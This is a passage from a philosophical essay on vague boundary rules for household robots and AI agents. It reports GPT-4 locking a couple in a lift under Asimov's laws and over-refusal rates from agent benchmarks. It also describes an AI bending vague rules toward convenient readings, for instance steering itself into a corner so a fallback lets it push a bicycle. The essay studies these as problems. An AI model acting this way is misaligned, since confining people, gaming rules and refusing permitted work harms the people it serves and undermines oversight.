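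If a law stays vague, judges sometimes have to decide cases that it leaves open. Endicott imagines a million people on trial for holding raves under a law against music that causes "serious distress", each rave almost exactly as loud as the one before. The first defendant is guilty and the last is not. Since the court can only convict or acquit, at some point it must convict one defendant and acquit the next, although their cases are almost identical. Endicott thinks the court could do no better there than flip a coin. He doesn't see this as a failure of the rule of law, because he considers resolving disputes that the law leaves open one of a court's basic duties.

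This duty suits a court better than someone writing a list. A court rules on one defendant at a time, usually after the harm has happened and someone has complained, while the robot needs to know in advance whether it may move the bicycle. Years of rulings might narrow the list, but they would not supply one on the day the robot arrives. Adopting supervaluationism would not teach judges how to rule, either. Silk argues in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law* that theories of vagueness affect legal theory and practice less than many people think. In the whale-oil case, supervaluationism accurately describes the court's predicament but gives the court no reason to prefer the sailor's use of "fish" or the zoologist's.

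### The AI itself

The robot will often be the only one present when a doubtful case comes up. It can observe the situation, and it can consider more ways of drawing a boundary than a designer could write down. Both are reasons to let it work out the admissible sharpenings itself.

He and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. They told the language model GPT-4 that it was operating a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In the scenario, the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Later, after being told that some time had passed, it let them out because continued confinement might do more harm than good. The laws stayed the same throughout,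 and the model itself determined how to weigh the harms. He and colleagues warn that a model told to minimise harm might count only physical injury on one occasion and include reputational damage on another.

An AI with a task to finish also has a conflict of interest. Under the strict rule, dropping a sharpening never removes an option and may add one. If someone sends the robot to fetch a bicycle and the only one in the hall is Ana's, it can finish the job by concluding that a person's boundary doesn't include her possessions. Under the lenient rule, the AI is tempted to add sharpenings, because a single permissive one is enough to permit an action.

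If training rewards the robot for finishing tasks and does not check how it interprets the rule, training will tend to favour convenient interpretations, even if the robot does not intend to bend the rule. People also tend to favour interpretations that suit them, which is one reason we don't let litigants judge their own cases.

A designer could let a robot under the strict rule add sharpenings but never drop them, and let a robot under the lenient rule drop them but never add them. The robot's changes to the list could then only reduce what it may do, though a robot that disliked a task could use such a change as an excuse to avoid it. Even if the list is fixed, the robot still has to interpret it. If the ownership sharpening protects "whatever Ana owns", the robot has to work out whether she owns the umbrella in the hall, and it may again prefer the convenient answer.

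### How far interpreters disagree

Asking several interpreters is an obvious safeguard against one that reads the rule in its own favour. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI interpreters agree about OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

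Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Three AI systems, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then used the whole specification to classify each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The OpenAI judge was also one of the five answering models. Any two judges agreed about 70 per cent of the time. The three judges' Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different readings of the specification's principles.

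On the requests where the five models' answers differed most, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7 per cent of cases. In 49.4 per cent, none of the answers satisfied all three judges. Even with so few judges, requiring unanimity instead of a majority made a fivefold difference. These requests were deliberately difficult, and ordinary ones would presumably produce less disagreement. Some of the objections also arose because two principles conflicted, which can happen even when neither is vague.

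Disagreement of this sort can be reduced. He et al. had a panel of AI interpreters judge whether responses complied with written rules in 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. Rewriting the rules on which the panel disagreed, much as a government agency clarifies a statute, made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent. So did telling the interpreters what method of interpretation to use.

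Greater consistency is useful if it comes from clearing up a misunderstanding, but a designer can also get it by leaving out things the rule should protect. If we rewrite "do not cross Ana's boundary" as "do not open anything that Ana has locked", the interpreters will agree much more often, but the rule will no longer protect her bicycle or the note about her health.

### Whether a panel is a fair sample

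If a robot acts whenever all members of a panel agree, it can easily miss an admissible sharpening that few people favour, even if the panel is a perfectly fair sample of interpreters. Suppose one interpreter in twenty thinks that a person's boundary includes unpublished information about her. A panel of three chosen at random has an 86 per cent chance of containing nobody who thinks so, and the panel would need 59 members to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Under the strict rule, a rare sharpening counts as much as a common one, so a panel that misses it may approve an action that the full list of sharpenings would not permit. Adding more language models may not help much, because models trained on similar text may overlook the same sharpenings.

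A panel can also be too strict. If the robot needs unanimous approval, one interpreter can block an action by misreading a request or overlooking a sentence in the rule. A single verdict doesn't show whether the interpreter made a mistake or drew the boundary differently.

The designer can test whether an interpreter's verdicts fit an admissible sharpening by asking it about many connected cases. If it classifies moving Ana's bicycle as crossing her boundary, but not moving Carl's in the same circumstances as crossing his, its verdicts do not fit any admissible sharpening. If it treats the two bicycles alike and gets the clear cases right, it has probably found a sharpening worth considering, even if every other panel member disagrees. Since the panel is then used to find sharpenings, it should include people the robot might affect. A lodger or someone who works nights may well think of a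 case that three language models and the designer have missed.

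## Can the strict rule leave an agent with nothing it may do?

Suppose Ana's household has agreed on the access, ownership and information sharpenings, and nobody wants to add or drop any. The robot follows the strict rule, so it may do only what all three permit. It could still end up in a situation where each action available to it violates at least one of the three. The rule would then permit nothing, and the robot could not comply by doing nothing, because it would still take up space in a corridor even if it switched itself off.

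The argument has four steps:

1. At any moment the robot has a limited number of options, of which standing still is one, and it has to take one of them.
2. The strict rule allows an option only if no admissible sharpening forbids it.
3. In some situations, for each option there is an admissible sharpening that forbids it.
4. So in those situations the strict rule allows none of the options, although the robot has to take one.

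The first step is true of any physical machine, and the second is the definition of the strict rule, so the conclusion depends on whether the third is true. The third holds in hopeless situations, such as when the robot's brakes fail on a ramp and it must hit either Ana or Carl, but it also holds in much milder ones.

### Stuck in the corridor

The robot has stopped in a narrow corridor in front of the door to Ana's room, which she keeps locked. She is not answering her phone, but she will be back at some point today. If the robot stays where it is, she will find her doorway blocked and will have to wait a few minutes for someone to carry the robot away. It can move aside, but only by pushing her unlocked bicycle along the wall. Or it can read a note about her working hours that somebody left in the shared folder, and ask a housemate to lift it clear before she returns. (The housemate is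 at work and will make the trip only if the robot can say when to come.)

| Option | Access | Ownership | Information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in front of the door | forbidden | permitted | permitted | indeterminate |
| Push the bicycle aside | permitted | forbidden | permitted | indeterminate |
| Read the note about Ana's hours | permitted | permitted | forbidden | indeterminate |

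Ana has restricted access to the doorway, but the landlord owns it, and blocking it reveals nothing about her. The other two rows follow the pattern of the bicycle and the note in the earlier cases.

The robot has two permitted options on each sharpening, so "The robot has a permitted option" is supertrue. Yet no option is super-permitted, because none is permitted on every sharpening. If P(a, s) means that action a is permitted on sharpening s, the corridor case satisfies ∀s∃a P(a, s), but the strict rule leaves the robot an option only if ∃a∀s P(a, s), which reverses the order of the quantifiers.

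*Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams 2011) gives an example with the same structure. There are only two sharpenings. John believes exactly what is true on one, and Paul believes exactly what is true on the other. Somebody's beliefs are then definitely ideal, but neither John's nor Paul's definitely are. The tree in the hedge was similar, since felling it definitely wronged someone, but there was no one it definitely wronged. In the corridor, the robot is definitely permitted to do something, but no particular action is definitely permitted.

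The corridor and the ramp differ in why the robot is stuck. On the ramp, every sharpening forbids both options, so "the robot has a permitted option" is superfalse, and any rule that gives real weight to bodily boundaries will have trouble with the case. In the corridor, each of the three sharpenings would leave the robot a permitted option if it were the only one. The robot is stuck there because the strict rule permits an option only if all three sharpenings permit it.

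An extra option can only help the robot, so paralysis should be rare in open spaces. A robot there has hundreds of ways to move, and each would have to be ruled out by at least one sharpening. Paralysis is more likely in tight spaces or when time is short. Consent also ends it. If Ana has told the robot that it may move her bicycle when it gets stuck, pushing the bicycle is super-permitted, so it makes sense for the household to ask her in advance.

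### Whether doing nothing is always safe

A designer might reject the third step because a robot can always stand still. If standing still never crossed a boundary on any sharpening, it would always be super-permitted, so the strict rule would always leave the robot at least one permitted option, though the robot might then be too passive.

An agent can cross a boundary by standing still. A robot that has parked on Carl's foot clearly crosses his boundary by staying there, so every admissible sharpening must count this as a crossing. The important question for the strict rule is how often it is doubtful whether standing still crosses a boundary.

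The strict rule can leave an agent with no permitted option when the agent is already doing something. Suppose the robot is steadying Ana on the stairs, with her consent, and she mutters "all right, that's enough". She may be withdrawing her consent or complaining about the number of stairs, and even someone who knew everything about her words and tone could not settle which. If she has withdrawn consent, the robot must let go. If she has not, letting go drops her on the stairs without her consent. Holding on is forbidden on one sharpening of "consent" and letting go is forbidden on the other, so the strict rule permits neither, even with only two options and two sharpenings. Telling the robot to "do nothing" does not help, because that could mean keeping its grip or ceasing to exert any force.

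Duties of care raise the problem in another way. A boundary rule forbids only crossings, so it usually doesn't cover a robot that watches a toddler wander off. But a designer may well want to hold the robot responsible, as Asimov did when he included harm "through inaction" in his first law. Such a duty is vague too. The robot may look away for a second but not for five minutes, and some lengths of time in between are borderline. If the toddler crawls into Ana's room, which she has left open for once, the robot must either follow, which may cross Ana's boundary, or lose sight of the child for what may be too long.

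In the same paper, Williams discusses a harder case, in which doctors and relatives must decide whether to switch off the life support of a patient who is borderline between alive and dead. They should switch it off if the patient is dead, but doing so would cause a death if the patient is alive. If a permitted option must be right on every sharpening, the doctors may neither stop nor continue. Williams instead calls both options "weakly permissible", meaning that nobody who stays neutral on whether the patient is alive is in a position to condemn either choice. A rule that only forbids boundary crossings would let the doctors continue, since the objection to treating a dead patient is that it wastes money, not that it crosses a boundary. The strict rule forbids both options once it must also cover a duty about resources.

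Even without such duties, the answer depends on what we compare an action with. One baseline is what would happen if the robot did nothing from now on. Compared with that, staying in the corridor changes nothing, so it crosses no boundary on any sharpening. The robot may stay, and the case calls only for caution. Another baseline is the corridor without the robot, and compared with that, staying blocks Ana's door. Davidad's model of a person includes the ability to walk out of the house, which suggests using the person's ordinary circumstances as the baseline, and that is closer to the second option.

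If we measure from inaction, a robot that drives into a doorway is responsible for arriving, but it could then stay all week without counting as doing anything further to Ana. That seems too permissive, and it is the wrong result in the case of Carl's foot. But if it is unsettled which baseline to use, some sharpenings will use inaction and others will use the alternative, so staying is again forbidden on some of them.

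A designer could still exempt one "safe state" from the strict rule, chosen for each kind of machine. For a lift, this would be standing at a floor with the doors open, because simply stopping might leave people between floors. The exemption is sensible engineering, but it does not follow from the strict rule, since the designer is deciding to accept certain possible crossings.

### "Do neither" is not advice

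In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams asks what someone who believes in truth-value gaps should say to an agent in this position. One answer is that the agent may choose an option only if it is true that the option is permissible. On this permission-centred reading, which corresponds to the strict rule, there is nothing the robot in the corridor may do, and the situation looks like a moral dilemma.

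Williams rejects this answer because the point of such a theory is to give advice that an agent can carry out. Someone with two options can follow the advice "do either" but not "do neither". He concludes that believers in gaps should treat an option as open unless it is true that the option is impermissible, which gives the lenient rule.

If the robot's program finds no permitted action, the robot still does something. It may repeat its last command, or it may halt in the corridor, which means staying in front of Ana's door, one of the options the program has just ruled out. A designer who supplies no fallback has therefore chosen the robot's default behavior without evaluating it.

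A respectable reason for the strict rule comes from an idea Williams mentions called moral safety, which holds that if it would be wrong to bring something about, it is also wrong to risk bringing it about. One could extend this from risk to indeterminacy and hold that the robot should not leave it indeterminate whether it has crossed a boundary. This is a good reason to take a clean option when there is one, but when there is none, every option violates the principle, so it no longer favours one over another.

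But the lenient rule also has a problem, which Williams shows with the example of a bower bird, a bird that loves blue things. You have promised to bring it something blue, but you have only a blue plastic spoon and a plastic fork whose colour is between green and blue. Bringing the spoon definitely keeps the promise, and bringing the fork is a borderline case of keeping it. Surely you should bring the spoon. The lenient rule allows either, because it is not true that bringing the fork breaks the promise.

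If the spoon is replaced with a red plastic knife, you must bring either the fork or the knife. Surely you should bring the fork, since the knife definitely breaks the promise. The strict rule forbids both, so it treats a doubtful case like a definite breach. The robot has the same problem if it can get out of Ana's way only by pushing the bicycle or by reading her plans in her locked diary.

Williams thinks that, among theories that give up classical logic or semantics, those with degrees of truth handle these cases best. The agent takes whichever option is permissible to the highest degree, so it prefers the spoon to the fork and the fork to the knife. In the corridor, however, all three options tie because each is permitted on two of three sharpenings. Splitting the ownership sharpening over the umbrella would break the tie, and majorities had the same problem.

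### Clean options first

A simpler repair is to keep the strict rule whenever it permits at least one option. The robot chooses among the super-permitted options if there are any, and otherwise among the indeterminate ones. This gives the right answer about the spoon, the fork and the knife, and in the corridor it allows any of the three options. On the ramp, both options are super-forbidden, so the robot still needs another principle, such as doing the least harm.

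Williams's own view in *Indeterminate Oughts* is slightly different. He counts both kinds of option as open to choice, so someone who brings the fork when he could have brought the spoon has not chosen impermissibly. But a moral agent will bring the spoon, and Williams finds fault with the agent who doesn't, though not with the act. Anyone who brings the fork has to decide arbitrarily that it counts as blue, and could as easily have decided that it does not. Even if he gets it right, his way of deciding is unreliable. Williams compares him to an unreliable coffee machine that sometimes makes excellent coffee.

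For people, this distinction affects whom we blame and for what. It matters less for a robot, because its designer wants a reliable machine and would build in the preference for the spoon either way.

A fallback can be abused. A robot that wants the bicycle out of the way could drive into the narrow part of the corridor, find that it has no super-permitted option left, and push. If driving in crosses no boundary, each step complies with the repaired rule when judged separately. Applying the rule to whole plans prevents this. "Drive in and then push the bicycle" is indeterminate, whereas "wait in the kitchen" is super-permitted, so the robot should have stayed in the kitchen. The fallback then covers only robots that got stuck through no foreseeable fault of their own.

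### If there is no fact about what to choose

Rinard's theory of indeterminate permissibility suggests a more austere response. It implies that what the robot should do in the corridor is indeterminate. Williams objects that this leaves us where we were when we asked for guidance.

It does give some guidance about sequences. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, explains this with a pair of bets based on an example from Adam Elga. You know nothing about whether some statement is true. Bet A loses 10 if it is true and wins 15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. If the statement has probability p, bet A is worth 15 − 25p and bet B is worth 25p − 10. The two values always add up to 5, so on every probability function at least one of the bets is worth taking. It is indeterminate whether refusing A is permissible, and the same is true of refusing B,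 but refusing both is determinately impermissible.

Bradley objects that the theory also rules out some reasonable caution. In Bradley's example, an urn holds 90 marbles, 30 red and the rest blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue and, on a separate draw, on "not red" than on "not blue", because they know the chances of red and "not red". No single probability function supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. On Rinard's view the combination is therefore determinately impermissible, although preferences like these are among the usual reasons for representing beliefs by sets of probabilities. Karge (2021) modifies the supervaluationist theory to handle both Elga's example and Bradley's.

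This objection does not apply to the boundary test. Here too, no single sharpening requires a robot to refuse both to read the note about Ana's health and to move her bicycle. But a sharpening of her boundary only forbids crossings and never requires one, so if the robot has something else to do, no sharpening forbids it to refuse both.

Rinard may well be right that it is indeterminate whether the robot in the corridor may push the bicycle, and that no theory will change that. But the robot still needs some basis for acting, even if it is not a further fact about what is permitted.

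### Options that are never better and sometimes worse

"No fact of the matter" also goes too far in some cases, as does the fallback that treats all indeterminate options alike. In a variant of the corridor case, the robot can stay, push the bicycle, or push the bicycle and also read the note, which is no longer of any use to it. Staying is forbidden on the access sharpening, pushing on the ownership sharpening, and pushing while reading on both the ownership and the information sharpenings. All three options are indeterminate, since each is also permitted on at least one sharpening. The fallback therefore allows the robot to push and read, while on Rinard's view it is indeterminate whether the robot may do so.

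But the robot clearly should not both push the bicycle and read the note. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one. Reading the note makes things no better if Ana's boundary includes her possessions, and worse if it includes information about her. Pushing the bicycle without reading the note therefore dominates doing both, so we can rule out doing both without choosing between the sharpenings.

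If an agent has finitely many options, a ban on dominated options always leaves it at least one. If one option dominates a second and the second dominates a third, the first also dominates the third, and no option dominates itself. Moving from a dominated option to one that dominates it therefore never leads back to an earlier option, so repeating the step must end at an option that nothing dominates. The ban also makes the earlier repair unnecessary, at least if all that matters is whether an option crosses a boundary. A super-permitted option dominates every indeterminate one, and an indeterminate option dominates every super-forbidden one, so the spoon dominates the fork and the fork dominates the knife.

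The answer is more complicated when crossings differ in seriousness. Suppose the only sharpenings are access and ownership. Staying would do Ana 10 units of harm on access and none on ownership, while pushing the bicycle all the way along the wall would do the reverse. The robot could also push it halfway, leaving her just enough room to squeeze past, with 3 units of harm on each sharpening. No other option dominates this compromise, but it is super-forbidden because it crosses her boundary on both.

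One policy is to exclude super-forbidden options first and dominated ones afterwards, which rules out the compromise. Another is to add up each option's harm across the sharpenings and choose the lowest total. This selects the compromise, with a total of 6 against 10. If the compromise did 9 units of harm on each sharpening, its total would be 18 and this policy would rightly reject it, since it would spare Ana almost nothing on either. A ban on dominated options alone would still allow it, because 9 is less than 10.

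Under ordinary uncertainty, we would add up across the possible cases. In a well-known example that Williams uses, ten miners are all in one of two shafts and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and doing nothing kills one. Someone who does not know where the miners are should do nothing, although he knows that this is not the best option in either case.

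Williams denies that such hedging is right when the matter is indeterminate rather than unknown. An option that is wrong on every sharpening is definitely wrong. Suppose the best life support for the borderline patient is extremely expensive and a less effective kind is cheaper. If the doctors were uncertain whether the patient was alive, the cheaper kind might be a reasonable compromise. But if it is indeterminate whether the patient is alive, Williams counts the compromise as definitely wrong, because the doctors should use the best treatment on sharpenings where the patient is alive and none on sharpenings where the patient is dead.

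His view suits the boundary test, which is meant to avoid actions that every sharpening forbids. A robot that pushes the bicycle halfway has crossed Ana's boundary wherever we draw it, and she can complain without first settling what her boundary includes. Adding up harms also brings back the question of how much weight each sharpening gets. Still, if the compromise did a hundredth of a unit of harm on each sharpening and the alternatives each did 10 units on one, refusing the compromise would seem too strict, and Ana would probably agree.

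### Making a judgment call and keeping to it

In the original corridor, none of the three options dominates another, so the robot still has to pick one. According to Williams, an agent in this position has to make a judgment call. The call is arbitrary, but in making it the agent resolves to treat later cases the same way.

His reason comes from Williams's *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014). Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine from which someone called Omega will emerge, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to pay Omega thousands of dollars later if Alpha pays about a hundred now, which is a good deal only if Alpha is Omega. If Alpha accepts, the broker then offers him half of his payment back to cancel the contract, which is a good deal only if he is not Omega. If Alpha accepts this too, he has lost half of his payment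 and Omega gets nothing. Each choice was best on one of the two sharpenings, but together they leave him worse off on both than if he had refused the first offer.

The robot can do the same to Ana. If it gets stuck three times and pushes the bicycle on Monday, blocks the door on Tuesday and reads the note on Wednesday, then by Wednesday it has crossed her boundary on every sharpening. If it had pushed the bicycle each time, it would not have crossed her boundary on two of the three sharpenings.

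Williams proposes a kind of scoreboard to prevent this. The scoreboard starts with all the sharpenings, and each action removes those on which it was wrong. The agent may do only what at least one remaining sharpening permits. Pushing the bicycle on Monday removes the ownership sharpening. Blocking the door on Tuesday is still allowed, because the information sharpening permits it, but it removes the access sharpening. On Wednesday only the information sharpening is left, so the robot may not read the note. There is therefore always at least one sharpening on which the robot has never crossed Ana's boundary. A designer could go further and have the robot do only what all the remaining sharpenings permit, in which case it would push the bicycle every time.

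When the robot is stuck, on each of the three sharpenings rolling a fair die is worse than some direct choice. On the access sharpening, for example, the die gives the robot a one-in-three chance of wrongly staying, whereas pushing the bicycle carries no such risk. Williams accepts this result for coins even though he thinks the agent should choose at random. In his view, someone who chooses at random makes up his mind and so binds himself later, while someone who lets a coin decide is trying to remain neutral. He finds this preference for deciding in person intriguing but puzzling. In a robot, which presumably picks at random by running a random-number generator, the useful difference is whether it records the outcome on the scoreboard.

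Waiting can also raise a problem. In another puzzle of Elga's, the broker pays Alpha a few extra dollars to postpone his decision by five minutes. He loses no options by waiting, so it seems obvious that he should. But if he knows he will then choose at random, he has an even chance of choosing wrongly on each sharpening, so on each one he does better by deciding now. Williams thinks that Alpha should wait and that the calculation is mistaken, because on the sharpening where Alpha is Omega, Alpha should expect to make the choice that is rational if he is Omega, and likewise on the other. A robot that has decided in advance how to break ties does not face the puzzle, though in the corridor it would be blocking Ana's door while it waited.

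Williams defends judgment calls by pointing out that a critic cannot condemn one without making the opposite call. Someone who objects to pushing the bicycle has to assume that Ana's boundary includes her possessions, which is unsettled. This defense works against a neutral critic, but Ana has no duty to be neutral about her own bicycle. She also did not make the call, and the robot that did has an interest in the result.

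Keeping to a call is also riskier for a robot under the strict rule than for Alpha. If pushing the bicycle once during an emergency in the corridor removes the ownership sharpening for good, the other two sharpenings permit the robot to move the bicycle whenever it is convenient. Williams describes a thinner version of his proposal in which the scoreboard is only bookkeeping and the agent does not change its mind about the indeterminate question. The robot could use the scoreboard this way, relying on the full list of sharpenings for ordinary decisions and turning to the scoreboard only when the full list permits no option. When Ana gets home, the robot can ask her which of the three she minds least, so that next time it has her consent.

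## How much harmless action the strict rule blocks

A robot is rarely wedged in a corridor. It can usually leave Ana's bicycle alone and do something else, so the strict rule permits at least one option. But the rule also blocks many actions that would have done no damage and that nobody would have minded.

### A model with twenty sharpenings

As a made-up example, suppose there are 20 admissible sharpenings, and each permits 95 per cent of the ordinary things a household robot might do. If they forbid actions independently, so that one forbidding an action makes another no more or less likely to forbid it, all 20 permit 0.95²⁰ of the actions, or about 36 per cent. If they all forbid the same actions, 95 per cent still pass. If no two forbid the same action, together they forbid 20 times 5 per cent, or all of the actions, and the robot may do nothing.

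The number of sharpenings is the same each time, so the cost depends on how far they disagree.

Independence is unrealistic, because admissible sharpenings must agree about the clear cases. Suppose that 90 per cent of the robot's ordinary actions clearly cross no boundary, that the other 10 per cent are borderline, and that each sharpening forbids half of the borderline ones. Each sharpening then permits 95 per cent of all actions, as before. Even if the 20 sharpenings disagree about the borderline actions as randomly as coin tosses, the strict rule blocks nearly all of those actions and still permits slightly more than 90 per cent of the total. Adding more admissible sharpenings cannot lower the figure below 90 per cent, because they would all permit the clearly harmless actions.

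Blocking a tenth of all actions can still be serious, because most jobs take several steps. If a job takes ten steps, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being borderline, the robot can finish only about 35 per cent of such jobs.

A dispute about self-ownership, the theory that people own their bodies and that many of their rights follow from this, suggests that the borderline share could be large. *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership* (Flanigan, 2020) describes critics who say that every way of making the theory's vague terms precise is either too permissive or so strict that it forbids polluting, or even interacting with other people. Flanigan replies that the theory doesn't need to make them precise. This reply doesn't help the boundary test, which works by making terms precise. If even one admissible sharpening counts a trace of exhaust in someone's lungs as a crossing,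 the strict rule forbids a petrol-powered delivery robot from driving down an inhabited street. Its designer would have to show that driving past people clearly crosses no boundary.

### Whether caution is worth the price

One argument for accepting that the strict rule blocks harmless actions extends the principle of moral safety from risk to indeterminacy. Under the extended principle, the robot must not leave it indeterminate whether it has crossed a boundary. Williams mentions this extension in a footnote, citing Roy Sorensen's discussion of vagueness and abortion, but does not adopt it. He classes it as a way of evading the problem, because it turns every borderline wrong into a definite one.

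The extended principle is too strong as a general rule. Even for ordinary risk, hardly anyone accepts it without limit, since every driver risks killing someone. It can also seriously burden people other than the agent. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, assumes that a foetus passes through a stage at which it is a borderline case of a person. On that assumption, the extended principle would forbid every abortion at that stage. Dougherty considers a community that binds itself to a similar restriction, and objects that the freedom it would give up matters more than removing the indeterminacy.

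Risk and indeterminacy also differ in what the agent can find out afterwards. A driver who takes a corner too fast may find out that he has hit somebody, but the robot will never find out that moving the bicycle was a crossing. Moving it may still leave bad feeling, which is a real but modest drawback. Dougherty suggests that when a noisy party ends at a borderline hour, the neighbours are left somewhere between resentment and no resentment, and the host somewhere between guilt and no guilt.

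A narrower argument suits the robot better. Whoever gave the robot its task gets the benefit of a borderline action, while Ana bears the intrusion, and the robot can usually wait or ask. If the robot wrongly leaves the note about Ana's health unread today, it can read the note tomorrow, but it can't undo having read it. The argument is much stronger for the note than for moving a bicycle half a metre, which the robot can reverse in seconds.

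A designer could therefore keep the strict rule for serious crossings and use the lenient rule for trivial ones. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* draws a distinction that might help separate the two. Injecting harmless saline into a stranger's arm violates his boundary, but injecting poison destroys his ability to maintain one, and the post treats the second as more important to prevent. A commenter adds that several forced saline injections a day might also destroy that ability. A robot with two rules would therefore have to count its trivial crossings, and the number that adds up to a serious one is also vague.

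### The opposite presumption in criminal law

Criminal courts seem to do the opposite of what the strict rule requires. If a criminal statute is still unclear after the usual methods of interpretation, the court reads it in the defendant's favour. American lawyers call this the rule of lenity. Roughly, the court convicts only if the statute forbids the conduct on every reasonable reading, which in effect applies the lenient rule to the defendant. In Endicott's story of the million ravers, a court that applied lenity to borderline cases would acquit everyone whose music was a borderline case of causing "serious distress".

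Under the rule of lenity, a court may punish someone only if the law clearly allows it. Locking someone up is itself a severe intrusion, so lenity is the strict rule applied to the court, which requires whoever is about to intrude on someone else to show clear permission.

Lenity also rests on fair warning, since it is unfair to imprison people for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not have known. This reason applies less to a robot that has to leave a bicycle alone. The robot isn't being punished, and it can often ask the owner first, while someone planning a rave cannot get a court's ruling in advance.

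The comparison still counts against the strict rule in one respect, because restricting the robot also restricts the people it works for. Carl can move the bicycle himself and argue with Ana later if he is strong enough. But if he is too frail to lift it and depends on the robot, the strict rule takes away a freedom that his neighbours have. Losing a tenth of all ordinary actions would matter a lot to someone in that position.

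### Hypotheses can be refuted, but sharpenings cannot

Some methods for making AI cautious have the same form as the strict rule, but they require agreement among hypotheses about the world instead of among sharpenings of a word. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that weights many models of its environment by how well they fit its observations. The agent considers the most credible models that together make up a fixed share of its confidence, say 95 per cent, and chooses the plan whose worst expected result among those models is best. If a mentor, who may be human, seems likely to do much better, the agent can let the mentor choose.

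Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, while the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. For any such event, there is a model in which everything goes on as normal until the event happens and all rewards are zero afterwards. Nothing observed so far counts against that model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among the models it considers and avoids the event. If the mentor causes the event and the rewards continue, the model is refuted.

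*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to single actions. One of its proposed safeguards rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a set limit under any sufficiently plausible theory. The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority could outvote that member, so the safe course is to follow the member who predicts the most harm.

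Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simulated game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. When the safeguard used a very long list of theories, it rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With a very short list, the safeguard rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. They list overcaution among the open problems, because a simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful.

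In these methods, evidence can shorten the list if the theories predict different observations, but sharpenings of a boundary all predict the same ones. Suppose the robot has a complete record of who bought Ana's bicycle, where it stood and how far it rolled. The access and ownership sharpenings fit this record equally well and differ only in whether what happened counts as a crossing. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities, so more footage of the bicycle will never favour one sharpening over the other.

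Bengio and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether the system records it. Evidence cannot separate the two theories as long as the recording works. But one of them may still be right, whereas a supervaluationist denies that any one sharpening is. Bengio and colleagues assume that probabilities can also represent ambiguities in the definition of harm. This is reasonable if the definition's writer had a particular meaning in mind, or if the epistemic theory of vagueness is true and one sharpening is correct.

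Evidence can still make a strict robot less cautious. The robot can learn that a drawer is unlocked, or that people treat a doubtful case as clear, which means some sharpening was never admissible. More observation will not reduce the caution due to real borderline cases, but a decision by the people concerned can.

### Needless refusals in current agents

Existing tests of overcaution measure mistakes more than the effects of vagueness, because each test case needs a right answer. They still show how often agents hold back for no good reason.

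*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, such as whether two documents had conflicting dates, so that the model should act in one and refuse or ask a question in the other. On average, the models were right 80.6 per cent of the time when they should have acted and 59.1 per cent when they should have held back. They failed 19.4 per cent of the tasks they should have done, and some of those failures were due to inability, so needless caution explains less than that. In these tests, the models more often erred by acting when they should have held back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting, with 79.0 against 76.5 per cent.

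*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in longer simulated exchanges, averaging about 15 turns. It counted an over-refusal when an agent needlessly refused a permitted task, or restricted it so much that the user could not properly complete it. In preliminary results, the over-refusal rate ranged from 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33 per cent for Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 also had the highest rate of unsafe completions, so its needless refusals look more like poor judgement about which tasks to refuse than a trade-off for safety. The strict rule would block harmless actions in addition to those lost through such errors, and would do so even if the agent's judgement were perfect.

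Some needless refusals happen because an agent is mistaken about who owns something. According to *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code and refused to modify them. The benchmark's designers responded by telling every agent at the start that the files belonged to it. Unlike the doubts about the bicycle, this mistake could be corrected by giving the agent a fact.

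Refusing some requests can also make a model more likely to refuse later ones. In an experiment in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), models saw example refusals before they received a legitimate task. Llama-3.1-8B refused none of these tasks without examples, but 14.8 per cent after 20 examples. The effect was smaller in other models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate rose only from 0 to 0.8 per cent. If a household robot behaved like Llama-3.1-8B, declining borderline requests all morning might make it refuse to vacuum the hall, and the strict rule would then block ordinary tasks as well as borderline ones.

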